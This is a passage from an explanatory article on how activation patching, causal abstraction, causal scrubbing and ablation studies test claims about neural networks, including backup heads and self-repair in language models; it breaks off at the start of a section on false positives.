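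In 2000 Lewis based a theory of causation on a similar pattern. In this later theory, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes it, c influences e if a substantial range of modest changes to c would change whether, when or how e occurs. A claim about a state's content is stricter, because it predicts which change in the output should accompany each change in the state.

Scenario matching tests that prediction by swapping in states from several other inputs and checking each time whether the output is the one the claimed explanation predicts for that combination. Suppose a researcher claims that a state represents whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural, and that the model uses it to choose between "is" and "are". Mueller illustrates patching on this task with the pair "The manager" and "The managers". Adding a second noun and a time lets the researcher test the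 claim against some rival explanations. In the table below, the base input is always "Today the manager of the shop", which the model continues with "is".

| Source of the swapped state | Difference from the base | Predicted verb | What another result could mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Today the managers of the shop" | Subject's number | "are" | The state does not control the verb's number, or another component makes up for the change |
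| "Today the manager of the shops" | Number of the other noun | "is" | The state tracks the nearest noun, or any plural noun |
| "Today the teacher of the class" | Both nouns, but not their number | "is" | The state carries something else that affects the verb |
| "Today the teachers of the class" | Both nouns and the subject's number | "are" | The effect depends on the particular noun |
| "Yesterday the managers of the shop" | Subject's number and the time | "are" | The state carries tense as well as number |

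In the first four rows, the predicted verb is also the one the source sentence would take, so a state that carried the model's entire answer would pass all four. It would fail only in the last row, where it would produce "were". Neither sentence would produce "are" without the swap, but the claim about number predicts it there because the swap should change the verb's number and not its tense.

The researcher should also run the swaps in the other direction, with a plural base and singular sources. A state that is enough to turn "is" into "are" may not be the only one in the network that signals a plural. If another component also signals a plural, a plural base will keep its "are" after the swap.

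### Comparing a network with an algorithm

A researcher can test a claim about a whole algorithm in the same way, by making matching changes in the algorithm and the network. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) describes how to do this. The researcher first writes the hypothesised algorithm as a causal model, a set of variables and rules that determine each variable from others. The researcher then aligns each variable with a location in the network, and finally performs interchange interventions on both the algorithm and the network. In the network, this is ordinary activation patching at the aligned location. In the algorithm, it means setting the variable to the value it has when the algorithm runs on the source input.

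Their example is a network that adds three numbers, $x$, $y$ and $z$. According to the hypothesis, it first computes $S = x + y$ at some location $L$ and then adds $z$. The test is whether

$$N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)$$

for every base $b$ and source $s$. The left side is the network's output on the base when $L$ has its activation from the source, and the right side is the algorithm's output on the base when $S$ has its value from the source.

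If the equality holds for every pair of inputs, and a corresponding one holds for the place where the network keeps $z$, the algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network. This means that the algorithm describes the network's causal structure correctly while leaving out detail. In general terms, a researcher can intervene on the network and translate the result into the algorithm's variables, or translate the intervention first and make it in the algorithm, and should arrive at the same place either way:

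$$\tau(N_i) = A_{\omega(i)}$$

Here $i$ is an intervention on the network, $\omega$ translates it into an intervention on the algorithm, and $\tau$ translates the network's resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. This idea descends from Lewis's families of counterfactuals. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) makes the connection explicit by treating having a particular causal structure as satisfying a number of counterfactual statements about interventions.

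A successful test gives more information than a probe. Geiger and colleagues point out that activations at $L$ may well correlate with $z$, so a probe could recover $z$ from them. But if swaps at $L$ always transfer the source's $x + y$ and never its $z$, the network does not use any information about $z$ that $L$ contains.

They also applied the method to networks that judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The sentences contained several quantifiers and negations, as in "every baker eats no bread". A network built on BERT reached 88% accuracy, and a simpler recurrent network only 46%. Interchange interventions showed that the BERT-based network partly realised an algorithm that compares the two sentences phrase by phrase, while the recurrent network showed no such structure.

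### Choosing scenarios that can tell rivals apart

The addition example also shows how a swap can succeed without supporting the hypothesis. Suppose one researcher thinks location $L$ holds $x + y$, while another thinks the network first computes $y + z$ and stores that sum in $L$. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6.

With (4, 5, 7) as the source, the first hypothesis predicts that the network will add the source's 4 + 5 to the base's 3 and output 12. The second predicts that it will add the base's 1 to the source's 5 + 7 and output 13. The result can therefore count against one of them. With (4, 5, 6) as the source, both hypotheses predict 12, since (4 + 5) + 3 = 12 and 1 + (5 + 6) = 12, so an output of 12 gives no reason to prefer either.

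A source that separates two hypotheses may not separate others. The table adds two more hypotheses, that $L$ holds $x + z$ or that it already holds the whole sum.

| Source | $L$ holds $x+y$ | $L$ holds $y+z$ | $L$ holds $x+z$ | $L$ holds $x+y+z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 5, 6) | 12 | 12 | 12 | 15 |
| (4, 5, 7) | 12 | 13 | 13 | 16 |
| (4, 6, 8) | 13 | 15 | 14 | 18 |

The source (4, 5, 7) cannot distinguish $y + z$ from $x + z$, whereas (4, 6, 8) separates all four. The reason is simple. The hypotheses $x + y$ and $y + z$ predict the same output whenever $x$ and $z$ change by the same amount between base and source:

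$$x' + y' + z = x + y' + z' \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad x' - x = z' - z$$

If a researcher draws all the numbers at random from 1 to 10, this happens in only 6.7% of pairs. But if the researcher builds each pair by adding the same amount to every number, it happens in all of them, and both hypotheses will pass every test. Geiger and colleagues used a pair of this kind, (1, 2, 3) and (4, 5, 6), to illustrate a swap. Their criterion avoids the problem because it requires agreement on all pairs of inputs, but nobody can test all pairs in a language model.

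A larger sample does not help if every pair in it has the same defect. The researcher has to list the rival hypotheses first, work out what each predicts, and choose source inputs for which the predictions differ. The researcher cannot do this for rivals that nobody has thought of.

*Modular Arithmetic* (2025) uses this kind of design to study how language models add and subtract three-digit numbers. The sums in each pair share one number, and the other number differs in every digit. No sum involves carrying, so each digit of the answer depends only on the digits in its own column. Suppose the base is 123 + 456 = 579 and the source is 241 + 456 = 697. If a group of neurons handles only the tens digit, replacing their activations in the base with those from the source should give 599, which is the answer to neither sum. These swaps cannot show how a model carries, which the paper investigates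 separately.

To test whether a network represents the carry in addition, researchers need some sums that produce a carry and some that don't. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, tests an algorithm for two-digit addition in which the carry is a separate variable. In 57 + 66 = 123, the units produce a carry. If a researcher replaces that carry with the value from 21 + 34, which has no carry, the algorithm predicts 113. If the network also answered 113 after the corresponding patch, that would be much better evidence that it represents the carry separately than some other wrong answer would be.

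### Interchange intervention accuracy

Real networks rarely match an algorithm on every swap, so researchers report the share of swaps on which they agree. This is interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). For a set $D$ of base–source pairs,

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbf{1}\big[\,N_{L \leftarrow s}(b) = A_{S \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big]$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the two outputs agree and 0 otherwise. The formula compares only final outputs. It is therefore a weaker test than causal abstraction, which also requires the intermediate variables to match.

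Geiger and colleagues, in their later *Causal Abstraction*, illustrate the measure with a task about four shapes, split into two pairs. The answer is "true" if the shapes match in both pairs or in neither. They wrote an algorithm that checks each pair and then compares the two results, and built a small network by hand to implement it. In one of their swaps, the base input is two pentagons followed by a triangle and a square, and the source input is a square and a pentagon followed by two triangles. The answer to each is "false", since only one pair matches. But if the base run receives the source's result for the second pair, both pairs count as matching, and the network answers "true". A location that only passed on the source's final answer would have left the output "false".

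The same task shows why an IIA needs a baseline. If a location has no effect on the output, the swap changes nothing. The algorithm also predicts no change whenever the base and the source have the same result for the pair in question. With three shapes chosen at random, a pair matches one time in three, so the two results coincide with probability $(1/3)^2 + (2/3)^2 = 5/9$, and the location would score 56%. In the addition task, which has many more possible outputs, a location with no effect would score only 6.7% for $x + y$. Researchers can avoid the problem by using only base and source inputs for which the algorithm predicts a change, and testing separately that the output stays the same when it should.

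Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, ran the addition test on a real transformer. They trained GPT-2 small to add three numbers from 1 to 10 and compared the rival algorithms at each of its 12 layers. They searched for variables using distributed alignment search (DAS), which adjusts a set of directions in the residual stream by gradient descent until swapping the state along them reproduces the algorithm's outputs as often as possible.

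Up to layer 4, swaps could transfer $x$, $y$ or $z$ alone, so the three numbers were still separate. By layer 11, swaps could transfer only the complete sum. In between, $x + y$ fitted better than $y + z$ or $x + z$, but none of the three fitted perfectly. Pîslar and colleagues suggest that the preference for $x + y$ comes from the order of reading, since GPT-2 can attend to $x$ when it processes $y$, but not to $z$, which comes later. The hypothesis that a subspace holds the complete sum was perfectly accurate at every layer, but it was uninformative because it attributes no intermediate step to the network.

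Pîslar and colleagues ask what one should conclude if 70% of swaps succeed. The algorithm might be mostly right, or it might be a completely misleading account of the network. They propose dividing the inputs among several algorithms, giving each the inputs on which it works well and leaving the rest unexplained. The share of inputs with a non-trivial explanation then measures how strong the combined hypothesis is. On a second task, in which GPT-2 small evaluated short logical expressions, no single algorithm covered more than half of the inputs at perfect IIA, but some combinations covered 75% or 88%.

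However, the division of inputs is based on the test results. It shows where each algorithm fits but doesn't explain why the network would switch methods between those inputs. A low score for one algorithm can also mean that none of the candidate algorithms describes what the network computes, or that the search failed to find the right directions.

### Changing what should not matter

If a hypothesis correctly identifies everything that matters for a behaviour, changing everything else should not affect that behaviour. *Causal Scrubbing* (2022), from the AI safety laboratory Redwood Research, turns this idea into a systematic test. The researcher keeps the content that matters according to the hypothesis, replaces the rest at random, and checks whether the model performs as well as before. Interchange interventions, by contrast, usually change the content that matters and check for a particular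 new output.

Redwood's example is a small network that receives three numbers. According to the hypothesis, component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, and component D combines their results with "or". The third number and component C are irrelevant. Two kinds of replacement should then be harmless:

- **Equivalent states.** On the input (5, 6, 7), the researcher can replace A's activation with the one it has on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both.
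- **Irrelevant states.** The researcher can replace C's activation with its value on any input. The same goes for the second and third numbers wherever they feed into A.

The algorithm makes many such replacements at once. It works backwards from the output and, at each step, picks at random from the inputs that the hypothesis treats as interchangeable. To test whether $L$ holds $x + y$ in the addition network, a researcher could run the base (1, 2, 3) with the activation of $L$ from (2, 1, 9). If the hypothesis is right, the output should stay at 6, since 2 + 1 equals 1 + 2. If $L$ holds $y + z$ instead, the output will be 1 + (1 + 9) = 11.

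Redwood measured the share of performance recovered, where 100% is the intact model's loss (its average prediction error) and 0% is the loss after randomly shuffling the correct labels. On a transformer that checks whether brackets balance, two partial hypotheses recovered 88% and 84%. Combining them into a more detailed hypothesis lowered the figure to 72% because it allowed more replacements.

Redwood Research also tested a common explanation of induction, the tendency to predict B after A when A was followed by B earlier in the text. On the standard account, an attention head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that came next. In a two-layer model, a simple version of this hypothesis recovered only 35% of the performance. The figure rose to 86% after the researchers allowed the head to compare three consecutive tokens and use more information from the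 first layer, and made special provision for three other heads. The standard account described the copying correctly but left out much of the information the heads relied on.

These percentages are hard to compare between hypotheses. A hypothesis that every detail of every activation matters allows no replacements, so it recovers 100% even though it explains nothing. The method also cannot distinguish two features that always coincide in the data. In the IOI sentences, for example, "the repeated name" and "the subject of the last clause" would allow the same replacements. The data must also contain suitable replacements, and long texts that agree in every respect that matters under the hypothesis may not exist.

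One of the researchers later admitted being unsure how to interpret the percentages. Buck Shlegeris, a co-author, wrote in a retrospective review that the main contribution had been negative results, and that nobody had yet produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy. Another researcher replied that the method had confirmed explanations of several small models, including one trained on modular arithmetic.

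### Relevance and role

A component can be relevant to a behaviour without doing what a researcher thinks it does. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish a component's causal relevance, which an intervention establishes by changing the behaviour, from its causal role, which is the operation it performs. In the addition network, patching the location of $x + y$ and patching the location of $z$ both change the answer. Scoring the size of each effect might rank the two locations, but it would not show that one holds a sum and the other a single number.

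Hu and colleagues draw a warning from research on zebra finches. Suddenly silencing a certain brain region disrupts the birds' singing immediately, but if the same region is permanently destroyed, the song suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing also disrupts circuits that receive signals from the region, so its effect does not isolate what the region itself contributes. Ablating part of a neural network can likewise change the network's behaviour because of how the remaining components respond.

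Hu and colleagues advise researchers to identify a role by first stating the operation and then deriving predictions from it. The predictions should cover where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities will change and how, and which will stay roughly the same.

*Beyond the Readout* (2026) gives an example from a model that writes numbers digit by digit. The experimenters divided the model's internal state for a number into D, which is directly coupled to the choice of the current digit, and L, which is not. Taking both parts from the same source made the model write the source's number in 79.9% of cases on average. When the parts came from different sources, whose numbers began with different digits, the current digit tended to follow the source of D. Swapping L alone did not have a comparable effect on that digit, but L had its own effect on later digits. Both parts were therefore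 relevant but acted at different times, which the success of the combined swap could not have shown.

Knowing what each part does is not enough to show how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment in which mice had to remember a planned movement during a delay. Neurons in both hemispheres of a motor area showed activity that predicted the movement. When experimenters briefly silenced one hemisphere, its activity was displaced but soon returned to the expected pattern. When they silenced both, the activity had not recovered by the end of the delay. Together, the two results suggest that either hemisphere can maintain the plan and that each can restore the other, which silencing one hemisphere alone could not have established.

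### Dependence along a chain

Researchers often explain a behaviour as a chain, in which component A affects B and B affects the output. But the output may not counterfactually depend on A, even if B depends on A and the output depends on B. Mueller gives an example due to the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker would not have ducked without the boulder, and would not have survived without ducking. But the hiker would also have survived if there had been no boulder, so survival does not depend on the boulder.

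Lewis accepted that dependence can fail to carry over in this way, and defined causation as a chain of dependences so that causation would still carry over. On this view, the boulder did cause the hiker's survival. Lewis thought this sounds wrong only because boulders generally endanger hikers, which is a different question from what happened in this case. Other philosophers reject his conclusion. Both sides accept that the last event in a chain may not change when the first one does, and this matters more to someone testing a network than the dispute does.

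Another case in the Stanford Encyclopedia's article is closer to what can happen in a network. Someone puts potassium salts into a fire, which turns the flame purple, and the flame ignites something nearby. The salts changed the flame's colour, but the ignition depended on its heat. Similarly, suppose B's activation is a pair of numbers, A affects only the first, and the output depends only on the second. Patching A changes B and patching B changes the output, but patching A does not change the output.

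Mueller cites Joseph Halpern's two conditions that would guarantee dependence along the chain. A must be able to bring about every value that B can take, and every path from A to the output must pass through B. A single neuron or attention head will rarely meet either condition, because many other components influence B and the number of paths around it grows rapidly with the number of layers. Mueller suggests that the whole residual stream could be an exception, because all the information has to pass through it, but this meets only the second condition. If A changes one direction of the stream and the output depends on another, the output still does not depend on A.

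Searching for a circuit by measuring effects on the model's output can miss intermediate steps. Mueller describes a circuit that continues numbered lists in Pythia 70M, a small language model. It included a feature for "the next item in a series" but no connections leading into that feature, so the circuit did not show how the model computed it. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's activation as the target instead of the model's output. This revealed earlier features that responded to particular numbers, then to lists of numbers, and then to increasing sequences. It also found features of doubtful relevance, such as one for numbers inside citations. Measuring local effects recovers the missing steps but can make the explanation much longer.

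### Two inferences and their hidden premises

Researchers use these tests to infer that a component is not relevant when intervening on it does not change the output. This inference assumes that if the component were relevant, this intervention would have changed this output. That assumption is false if another part of the network can do the same job, whether it was already active or takes over after the ablation. It is also false if, in activation patching, the source input does not differ from the base input in the respect that matters, or if the metric used in either test cannot detect the change.

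The second inference is "the output changed as predicted, so the claim is true". This assumes that the predicted change would not have occurred if the claim were false. That assumption fails for the source input (4, 5, 6), where a false hypothesis about the sum predicts 12, just as the true one does. It can also fail when the swap produces the right output by a route that the network does not use in ordinary runs.

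## Why can removing a part that matters leave the output unchanged?

An ablation gives a false negative when removing a part that matters has no measured effect, for instance because another part of the network compensates. Philosophers and lawyers knew this problem long before neural networks existed, and their two standard cases correspond to two ways an ablation can mislead.

### Two stones and one bottle

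Mueller borrows an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy each throw a stone at a bottle. The stones strike at the same moment, and either alone would have shattered the bottle. On Lewis's definition, the breakage does not causally depend on either throw, because the bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown. Yet the stones plainly broke the bottle. This is called overdetermination, where two or more causes act at once and each is sufficient without the others.

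Now suppose that Suzy's stone arrives first and Billy's flies through the space where the bottle had stood. Only Suzy's stone broke the bottle, but if she had not thrown, Billy's would have broken it a moment later. This is called preemption, where one cause produces the effect and another would have produced it if the first had been absent.

Lawyers ask whether harm would have happened "but for" someone's act. Dyrkolbotn (2017), in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*, finds it hard to see how this test could be wrong when it identifies a cause, but objects that it identifies too few. Theories that try to improve on the test disagree about some cases. In one such case, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. He would still have died without Jane's half. Some theories conclude that Jane did not cause the death,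 while Dyrkolbotn counts her as a contributor.

Networks can contain all these arrangements. Two attention heads may both write the right name into the residual stream when one copy is enough for a later component. Or one head may write the name, and another would write it only if the first failed. Like Jane, a head may also supply half of a signal that another head supplies in full. Researchers do not have to settle what counts as a "cause", but they do have to say whether they are asking if a head contributed to the output on this run or if the output would have changed without it.

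### What noising and denoising detect

Logic gates make the differences easy to work out. Suppose two components each have the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. An OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is 1, and an AND gate outputs 1 only if both are. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adds an ADDER gate, in which each component contributes its own share, here 0.5.

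In preemption, a main component again has the value 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run. A standby component has access to the same information but stays at 0 while the main one is working. The output is 1 if either component is 1. If a researcher ablates the main component in the clean run, the standby switches to 1, so the output is still 1.

| Component tested | Clean run (output 1): noise it alone | Clean run: noise both | Corrupted run (output 0): denoise it alone |
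|---|---|---|---|
| Either input of an OR | 1 (no effect) | 0 | 1 (full effect) |
| Either input of an AND | 0 (full effect) | 0 | 0 (no effect) |
| Either input of an ADDER | 0.5 (half) | 0 | 0.5 (half) |
| Main component with a standby | 1 (no effect) | 0 | 1 (full effect) |
| The standby | 1 (no effect) | 0 | 0 (no effect) |

Denoising finds both inputs of an OR, and noising finds both inputs of an AND. Neither test finds the standby, because its activation is 0 in both the clean and corrupted runs, so each patch replaces a zero with a zero. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that tests on the intact model cannot always identify a backup. In their example, a dormant backup and an irrelevant component have the same activation, gradient and effect when ablated alone, and they differ only after the main component is removed.

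Mueller writes that simple ablations would find the main component in such a case but miss the standby. The table shows that if the standby is perfect, ablation misses the main component too. In real models the standby is usually imperfect, so ablating the main component has a small effect that a researcher may miss.

An automatic search that noises edges one at a time, as ACDC does, keeps one of the two edges into an OR gate. But Chen and colleagues point out that gradient methods can miss both, because they score every edge in the intact model, where neither seems to matter.

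### Averaging over sets of components

A natural remedy is to measure each component's effect against many different backgrounds. The Shapley value, which comes from the theory of cooperative games, does this systematically. Let $v(T)$ be the output when the components in a set $T$ work normally and all others are ablated. The Shapley value of component $i$ among $n$ components is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{T \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|T|!\,(n-|T|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(T \cup \{i\}) - v(T)\big]$$

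where $N$ is the set of all the components. This is the average amount that $i$ adds if the researcher switches the components on one by one in random order. In a two-part OR, the component that comes on first raises the output from 0 to 1, and the other adds nothing. Each component comes first in half of the orders, so each gets $(1+0)/2 = 0.5$. Noising had given both of them zero. The standby also gets 0.5, because the average includes the case in which it works without the main component.

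A set of $n$ components has $2^n$ subsets, or about 67 million for the 26 heads in the IOI circuit and about $2 \times 10^{43}$ for all 144 heads of GPT-2 small. In practice, researchers therefore have to estimate the average over subsets from a sample. Many of the subsets also leave most of the network ablated, so the average depends partly on how the model behaves far from its normal operation.

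Averaging also hides whether the model can do without a component, which may be what a researcher most wants to know. Each input of an AND gets 0.5 as well, since it adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes last, and each input of the ADDER also gets 0.5. With 100 interchangeable copies sharing the credit, each would get 0.01, which is easy to mistake for irrelevance.

Gong and colleagues ask a narrower question, which is how much a component's ablation effect grows once a chosen set of other components has been removed. Answering it takes much less compute, with two runs of the model for each candidate plus two shared runs. In an OR gate, removing one input raises the other's effect from 0 to 1. In an AND gate, it lowers the other's effect from 1 to 0, and in an ADDER gate it changes nothing. The comparison therefore distinguishes gates that the Shapley value treats alike, but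 the researcher has to know which components to remove first.

### Do single-component searches miss much?

Mueller argues that searches that test one component at a time systematically miss redundant causes. Redundancy is common in neural networks, which engineers can often shrink considerably with little loss of performance. Two components can also be redundant on the sentences used in a test even if their functions generally differ. In Mueller's example, one neuron detects geographical terms, another detects political terms, and both promote the names of countries.

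Saturation can hide the effect of removing a neuron. Suppose two neurons feed into a later component whose activation is $1/(1+e^{-x})$, where $x$ is −3 when neither neuron is active and each active neuron adds 6. The activation is then 0.05 with no active neuron, 0.95 with one and almost 1 with both. When both are active, ablating one lowers the activation by less than 0.05, while ablating both lowers it by 0.95. Testing each neuron separately would therefore make both look unimportant, though together they account for almost all of the activation.

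Mueller accepts that effects in networks generally add up, so each component makes some measurable difference, as in an ADDER, and a sufficiently sensitive search should find it. But researchers usually keep only the components whose effects exceed a threshold, and a redundant component is more likely to fall below it. Mueller also thinks that missing a few components matters, because a model may encode some kinds of information more redundantly than others, and searches would then keep missing the same kinds.

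Mueller concedes that although researchers had found preemption in language models by 2024, nobody had shown simultaneous overdetermination in a large one.

Chen and colleagues have since come close in GPT-2 small by searching for the IOI circuit with both noising and denoising. They classified edges found only by denoising as OR edges, edges found only by noising as AND edges, and edges found by both as ADDER edges. Removing a single OR edge then changed the output very little, but that result alone is weak evidence, since OR edges were by definition edges that noising had missed. The stronger evidence is that the edges entering an OR gate came almost exclusively from components to which Wang and colleagues had assigned the same function, whereas AND gates typically combined different functions.

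Noising a single edge also helps to rule out preemption, because it directly changes the input to only one receiving component. The component at the start of the other edge therefore cannot have switched on in response, but components after the receiver could still have compensated.

*Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) followed attention heads in Pythia-14M during training, as the model learned to use context to interpret ambiguous words. After 2,000 training steps, ablating two heads in the same layer did much more damage to that layer's representations than ablating either alone. By the end of training, ablating one of the two did nearly as much damage as ablating both. Redundancy in a model may therefore change as it learns. But ablating two heads whose effects simply add up would also do more damage than ablating either alone, so this experiment does not establish strict overdetermination.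 This experiment and the work on GPT-2 small both used models that are tiny by current standards, so Mueller's question about large models remains open.

### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

The evidence for preemption began with an experiment in which Wang and colleagues knocked out all three Name Mover Heads in GPT-2 small at once. Surprisingly, the logit difference fell by only 5%. They then searched the ablated model for heads that directly affected the output and selected the eight strongest as Backup Name Mover Heads. In the intact model, four of the eight behaved much like the regular Name Movers. Of the other four, two copied both names equally, one favoured the first mention of the repeated name, and one seemed to track the subjects of clauses.

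The circuit was still incomplete with the backups included, and parts of the model outside it could still produce much of the logit difference. Wang and colleagues compared the circuit with the full model after removing the same heads from both. The two stayed similar when they chose the heads at random or by type. When they chose heads one by one to make the gap as large as possible, it reached 3.09, or 87% of the model's original logit difference.

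They suspected that backups came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of a network and so rewards robustness to damage. But in *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's Chinchilla trained without dropout, so dropout is not necessary for this behaviour.

McGrath and colleagues prompted Chinchilla for facts, such as which sport Honus Wagner played (baseball), and measured each layer's importance in two ways. A layer's direct effect is how much its own output raises the logit of the model's preferred next token. Its total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated by replacing its output with its output on other prompts, so it includes how later layers react. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, even though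 one would expect it to be at least as large, since ablation also deprives later layers of information they may need.

This happened because later layers changed their behaviour. When the researchers ablated one attention layer, a later one contributed more, while the rest hardly changed. Late MLP layers, which normally lowered the logit of the preferred token, lowered it less. These changes typically restored about 70% of the lost effect. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads to replace severed ones, though they admitted that the comparison was inexact because the network did not recover fully.

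Both studies used narrow sets of prompts. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested individual attention heads on ordinary text, using a million tokens from the Pythia models' own training data. They defined self-repair as

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the change in the right token's logit after the ablation and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the logit and ablating it costs only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

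Many heads in the later layers of several model families showed self-repair, but it was partial on average and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the rest of the network overcompensated, so the model performed better without the head. For certain heads, the direct effect on a token barely predicted how much ablating the head would harm the model's prediction. A researcher therefore cannot correct an ablation score by assuming that the network repairs a fixed share of the damage.

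### What does the repairing?

Part of the repair comes from the final normalisation step (LayerNorm in many models) rather than from a backup component. This step divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length before the transformer converts it into logits. Ablating a head usually shortens the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and amplifies everything that remains.

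Rushing and Nanda write the effect of ablating a head in the last layer as

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'}-1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after the ablation. Suppose the right token's logit is 10, the head directly contributes 0.5, and the divisor shrinks enough to make $S/S' = 1.02$. The logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31. A 2% change in scale has hidden more than a third of the head's contribution, although no other component has taken over its work. Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalisation may account for about 30% of self-repair. For one head they examined closely, the divisor shrank on 91% of tokens under resample ablation and on every token under zero ablation.

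Another part of self-repair comes from components that oppose the answer. Some attention heads detect which token the model is about to predict and lower its logit. Suppose a head adds 3.0 to the logit of "Mary", and a later head responds by subtracting half of that. Ablating the first head removes both contributions and lowers the logit by 1.5, so the formula gives a self-repair of 1.5 even though nothing else in the model has supplied the name. Self-repair can therefore hide a component's importance even when there is no second realiser.

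In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) measure these sources separately on the IOI task. When they ablated the ten heads in GPT-2 XL that contributed most to retrieving the right name, the network offset 0.97 logits of the loss. Of this, 0.32 came from weaker suppression, 0.51 from the combined changes in all the other heads and MLP layers, and the rest from normalisation.

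Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, go further and argue that self-repair generally releases opposition that was already present. They studied four instruction-tuned models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, as they judged whether statements were true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for just over half of the effect. The researchers varied the strength of these neurons' signal from its normal value, through neutral, to the value for the opposite answer, rather than deleting it, and measured the contribution of later components.

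A backup that waits for a failure should stay flat until the signal drops below some level and then rise. The contributions instead changed roughly in a straight line:

$$E(\lambda) = \text{own} + \gamma\lambda$$

Here $\lambda$ is the strength of the signal, which runs from 1 (normal) to −1 (opposite), and $\gamma$ is the component's fixed sensitivity to it. Of 81 later directions, 68 responded reliably. As the signal weakened, 52 of these contributed more to the right answer and 16 contributed less. Lines fitted to three signal strengths predicted the results at strengths in between reasonably well. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the compensation that Ahmad and colleagues checked. This need not contradict the earlier estimate of 30%, because deleting a signal shortens the residual stream, but replacing it with its opposite may not.

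This is good evidence against a sudden switch, at least on this one task, but weaker evidence against backups. Ahmad and colleagues call a component a counterweight whenever $\gamma$ is negative, which includes a head that helps a little in the intact model and more when others fail. The backup heads in GPT-2 small are like this. Gong and colleagues found that these heads were already active in the intact model, where they directly contributed 0.57 to the logit difference. After the Name Movers were ablated, the backups contributed 1.68, and the total fell only from 2.57 to 2.29. When Gong and colleagues held the backups at their original outputs after the ablation, the logit difference fell by another 0.57, so the backups had been compensating for part of the loss.

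### Does self-repair grow with the size of the model?

Gupta and colleagues compared six Pythia models after removing heads that directly contributed 0.5 logits in each. The smallest model, with 410 million parameters, compensated so strongly that its logit difference ended slightly above the original value. In the largest, with 12 billion, the logit difference still fell by 0.38. The small model normally suppressed the right name by about 1.1 logits and the large one by only 0.2, so the large model had much less suppression to release.

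By contrast, *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) reports the strongest compensation in two of its larger models. Ablating the five heads most responsible for induction in each model destroyed up to 63.7% of the model's gain on repeated sequences, but only 4.7% in GPT-2 medium and 3.6% in GPT-2 large. However, five heads are a smaller share of a larger model, which may simply have more heads doing the same job. Gupta and colleagues avoided this problem by matching the size of the lost contribution instead of the number of heads.

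Backups can also exist when net repair is small. In the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model, the other heads together restored only 0.07 logits after a somewhat larger ablation. Yet when Gupta and colleagues prevented the most responsive of these heads from changing, the loss grew by about 0.30. They suggest that helpful and harmful changes may partly cancel out. It took 34 heads to account for 90% of the helpful response, compared with one in the 1-billion-parameter model.

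Experiments that look for a backup can miss one that exists. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) took four models, removed circuits that represent whether something is alive, and searched what was left with EAP-IG. It found no compact circuit that could reproduce the behaviour. This is evidence against a second circuit of the same kind, but such a search could miss a response spread thinly over dozens of heads.

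Gong and colleagues looked for backups in eight models other than GPT-2, from six families. They used their method to choose extra induction heads to add to an incomplete circuit. These heads did better than randomly chosen heads in all eight models, but better than the model's next-strongest induction heads in only five. Their measure also only weakly predicted how much repair an individual head did (average rank correlation 0.12 across twelve tests). Backup behaviour thus extends beyond GPT-2, but it is still hard to predict which components will provide it.

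### Sudden and lasting damage

In the mouse experiment that Li and colleagues published in 2016 and Hu and colleagues describe, the two hemispheres behaved like the inputs of an OR gate, because the planned movement recovered during the delay unless both were silenced. After the silencing ended, the silenced hemisphere itself recovered with help from the other side. An ablated transformer head cannot recover in this way, because a transformer processes each token in a single forward pass. Any compensation during that pass has to come from components that run in parallel with the head or after it.

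The 2015 zebra finch study by Otchy and colleagues shows the opposite mistake. A researcher who had seen only the sudden silencing might have concluded that singing requires the silenced region, but birds that permanently lost the region recovered their song. Ablations in language models are almost always sudden, because the weights stay fixed and the model has no opportunity to adapt. Removing a head and continuing training would be the counterpart of a permanent lesion. If the behaviour returned, that would show that the network could learn another way to produce it, but not whether it already had one.

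## Why can an intervention change the output when the claim is false?

Interventions can also produce false positives, where the output changes as a claim predicts but the claim is false. In most of the cases below, the effect is real and repeatable, so testing more inputs of the same kind would not expose the mistake. The mistake is to infer from the effect that the network normally works as claimed.

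### A part can be necessary without carrying relevant content

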